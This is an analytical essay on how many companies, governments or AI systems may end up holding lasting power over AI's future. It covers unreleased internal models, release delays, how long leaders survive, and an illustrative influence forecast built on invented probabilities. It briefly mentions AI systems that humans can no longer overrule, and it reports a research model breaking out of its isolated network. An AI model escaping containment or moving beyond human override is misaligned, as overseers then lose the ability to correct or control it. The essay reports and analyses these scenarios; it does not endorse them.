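Suppose that three American and two Chinese companies have systems of similar strength when the outcome settles. These five developers count as five relevant actors if they act for themselves, but as two if their governments take control. There may be only one relevant actor if both governments have already handed enforcement to a common AI system that they can no longer overrule.

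AI systems are the hardest to count. If all five companies let copies of the same model make their main decisions, and the copies pursue the same goal, the companies may behave as one actor. A single company that runs three models with conflicting goals might contain three actors. Today's count would then be useful mainly for identifying who trained the systems.

People were openly debating this possibility by late 2026. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi wrote that many people had declared themselves against handing the future over to AI, but that strong forces would push towards it once superintelligence existed. Competition is one such force, and opposition in principle may have little effect if nobody can act on it without falling behind competitors.

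The record since 2017 gives little evidence about what governments will do once AI can threaten them. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project in 2020 and suggested that states would act mainly as regulators, which has been roughly true in the six years since. But during that time governments had little reason to take over a technology that couldn't yet threaten them.

Control of a company can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anyone who expects a company to behave as it does now is assuming that its owners, leaders and legal duties will stay the same, and that it will remain at the frontier.

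### Models that outsiders can't test

Some models missing from the public rankings have a restricted public version, such as Fable 5 for Claude Mythos 5, but others have none. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was better than Mythos 5.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who told the news site Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that some staff wanted to keep the best models internal permanently or stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried about a model may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Some public evidence supports their claim about the models' power. Mills notes that an Anthropic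 mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

Holding models back makes a follower look closer than it is. If a leader waits nine months before it releases a model and a follower waits two, a measured lag of seven months is really one of 14:

true lag = measured lag + leader's wait − follower's wait

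If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, followers would appear to catch up even if the real gap was growing. Release delays are likely to get longer. OpenAI's September pause, which began after a research model broke out of its isolated network, lasted less than two weeks, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). But the company has since adopted stricter rules that it says may slow its releases. That could widen the gap between its internal and public models for years.

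Many AI researchers expect more secrecy once AI can do their jobs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers clearly addressed whether companies would release such models. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One thought developers would never sell the large model they had trained, only cheaper models distilled from it. Public rankings would then compare the distilled models rather than the frontier models. Others pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a habit of boasting.

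Secrecy probably matters more for the gap between leaders and followers than for the gap between the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong unreleased models, so there may still be two companies at the real frontier. But outsiders can't check this, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

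Keeping models internal may also change the count. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that releases make power less concentrated because they give many different people access to frontier AI. A customer who can lose access at any time is not a relevant actor, but a rival that uses the model for its own research might become one. Slowing down may not prevent concentration either. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. That seems most likely if its rules also bind the companies trying to catch up.

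### How long the present leaders have to last

Two of the three leaders in 2017 were still leading nine years later. If each leader faces the same risk of dropping out every year, that implies a yearly risk of about 4.4 percent. A current leader would then have an 87 percent chance of still leading in three years, 64 percent in ten years and 41 percent in 20.

These figures depend on a single exit. If we leave out the Human Brain Project because it was never in the same race, there are no exits among the two remaining leaders. If we start from the 2022–23 list instead, Meta has arguably dropped out of the top three after only three or four years. We can therefore conclude little more than that leaders often last several years and that a newcomer can join them within about five.

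The date of lock-in also affects whether other trends can continue until then. Spending that triples every year grows 27-fold in three years, which is conceivable for AI. In 20 years it would grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion, so the trend must end long before then, and the number of developers left will depend on what follows. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not. If they arrive that soon, today's field is a good guide to which developers will be there at the start. For a lock-in in the 2040s, today's field is hardly a better guide than the 2017 survey was for 2026, and probably a worse one.

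If permanent outcomes can be fixed soon, today's leaders will probably still be leading, and the takeoff may also be fast, which favours a small number of actors. A later date gives governments, newcomers and AI systems more time to replace the companies of 2026. Because the number of actors and the survival of today's leaders both depend on the date, estimating them separately and then combining the averages is a mistake.

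### A new technical method

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) argues that AI develops through long quiet periods broken by sudden shifts that reorder the competition. It identifies five eras since 1943. The present one began in 2017 with the transformer, and the paper subdivides it at events such as GPT-3, ChatGPT and the first reasoning models.

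Google researchers invented the transformer, but OpenAI gained the most from it. Cottier and colleagues found that the ten largest documented language models used Google's inventions about three times as often as OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had the largest training run. Inventing the transformer didn't secure the lead for Google, partly because Google published it. A company that made a similar discovery in 2026 would be more likely to keep it secret.

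Later shifts have changed the leadership less. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 wiped $589 billion off the stock market without giving a Chinese developer the best model. Most new methods help the companies with the most chips, so a bigger threat to the established developers is a method that needs far less compute or runs badly on the chips they have bought.

Baciak and colleagues predict that groups of small, specialised models will beat large general ones for most institutions. Their measure of success combines capability with trust, price and compliance with local law. It might predict what a European bank will buy, but it is of little use for predicting who could dominate the world, because a conqueror would not need to comply with local law. They also assume that trust falls as models grow, and two of the three work for a company, Ekta. It is also much easier to divide the past into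 eras than to predict when the next one will begin.

A new method of developing AI could raise or lower the count. Dozens of developers might reach the frontier if the method were cheap and public. But if it were secret and hard to rediscover, a single laboratory might pull ahead of everyone else, including today's leaders.

### An illustrative forecast

A forecast that gives only one number hides most of this uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of one relevant actor when the outcome settles, a 50 percent chance of four and a 30 percent chance of 20. These probabilities and all those below are invented. The average is 8.2 actors (0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 20), which matches none of the three cases.

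The average number of actors is also a bad guide to how much influence each will have. If actors share influence equally, dividing 1 by the average of 8.2 gives each about 12 percent. But the expected share is the probability-weighted average of the shares in the three cases, which is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 34 percent. The single-actor case contributes nearly three fifths of this despite having only a one in five chance, while the case with 20 actors contributes just 1.5 percentage points.

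This 34 percent applies to whoever turns out to be an actor, and company A, a current leader, may not be among them. The next table adds A's chance of being an actor in each case.

| Actors | Chance | Share of each actor | Chance that A is one | A's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 30% | 5% | 40% | 0.6% |
| All cases | 100% | 34% on average | | 10.9% |

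Company A can expect about 11 percent of the influence, less than a third of what a company certain to survive can expect. Most of A's 11 percent now comes from the case with four actors. If A has two equally strong rivals today, the three together can expect about a third of all influence. The other two thirds would go to governments, newcomers, AI systems or companies that are further behind today.

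Giving more probability to a concentrated field barely raises A's expected share. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points of probability from the case with four actors to the case with one, the expected share of whoever is an actor rises from 34 to 41.5 percent. A's rises only from 10.9 to 11.6 percent, because A would probably not be the one actor.

The date of lock-in makes a much larger difference. The same forecast could be an even mixture of early lock-in (in about three years) and late lock-in (in about 20 years). The three percentages in each cell below are for one, four and 20 actors, in that order.

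| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each number of actors | 30%, 60%, 10% | 10%, 40%, 50% |
| Chance that A is one of them | 25%, 70%, 90% | 5%, 20%, 30% |
| A's expected share | 18.5% | 3.3% |

A's expected share is nearly six times as large if lock-in comes early. Since the two dates are equally likely, about 85 percent of A's expected influence comes from the early one. Someone who wants to affect the long-term future by working with today's leaders should therefore concentrate on plans that would produce results within a few years.

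At company A, the adviser with a one in ten chance of changing her organisation's position has an expected share of about 1.1 percent of the whole decision. That is roughly half what she would have if A were certain to remain one of five equals, and a ninth of what she would have if A were certain to be the only actor. Her expected share would be 3.4 percent if she could wait until the field had settled and then advise any one of the actors, but leaders about to gain permanent power may have little interest in new advisers. If her present influence would last, she does better to start now unless she has more than about a one in three chance of equally good access later. If there is an even chance that her influence fades before then, the threshold falls to about one in six.

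Her influence might also last longer than the company's lead. Someone who changed the minds of OpenAI's researchers in 2017 may have affected Anthropic too, because so many of them went there. An adviser who helped write a law or a safety standard might influence whoever was in charge later, including the newcomers and governments that hold most of the influence in this forecast. The calculation leaves this out and also treats the number of actors as fixed, although a present leader could change that number by publishing its methods, merging with a rival or supporting a treaty.
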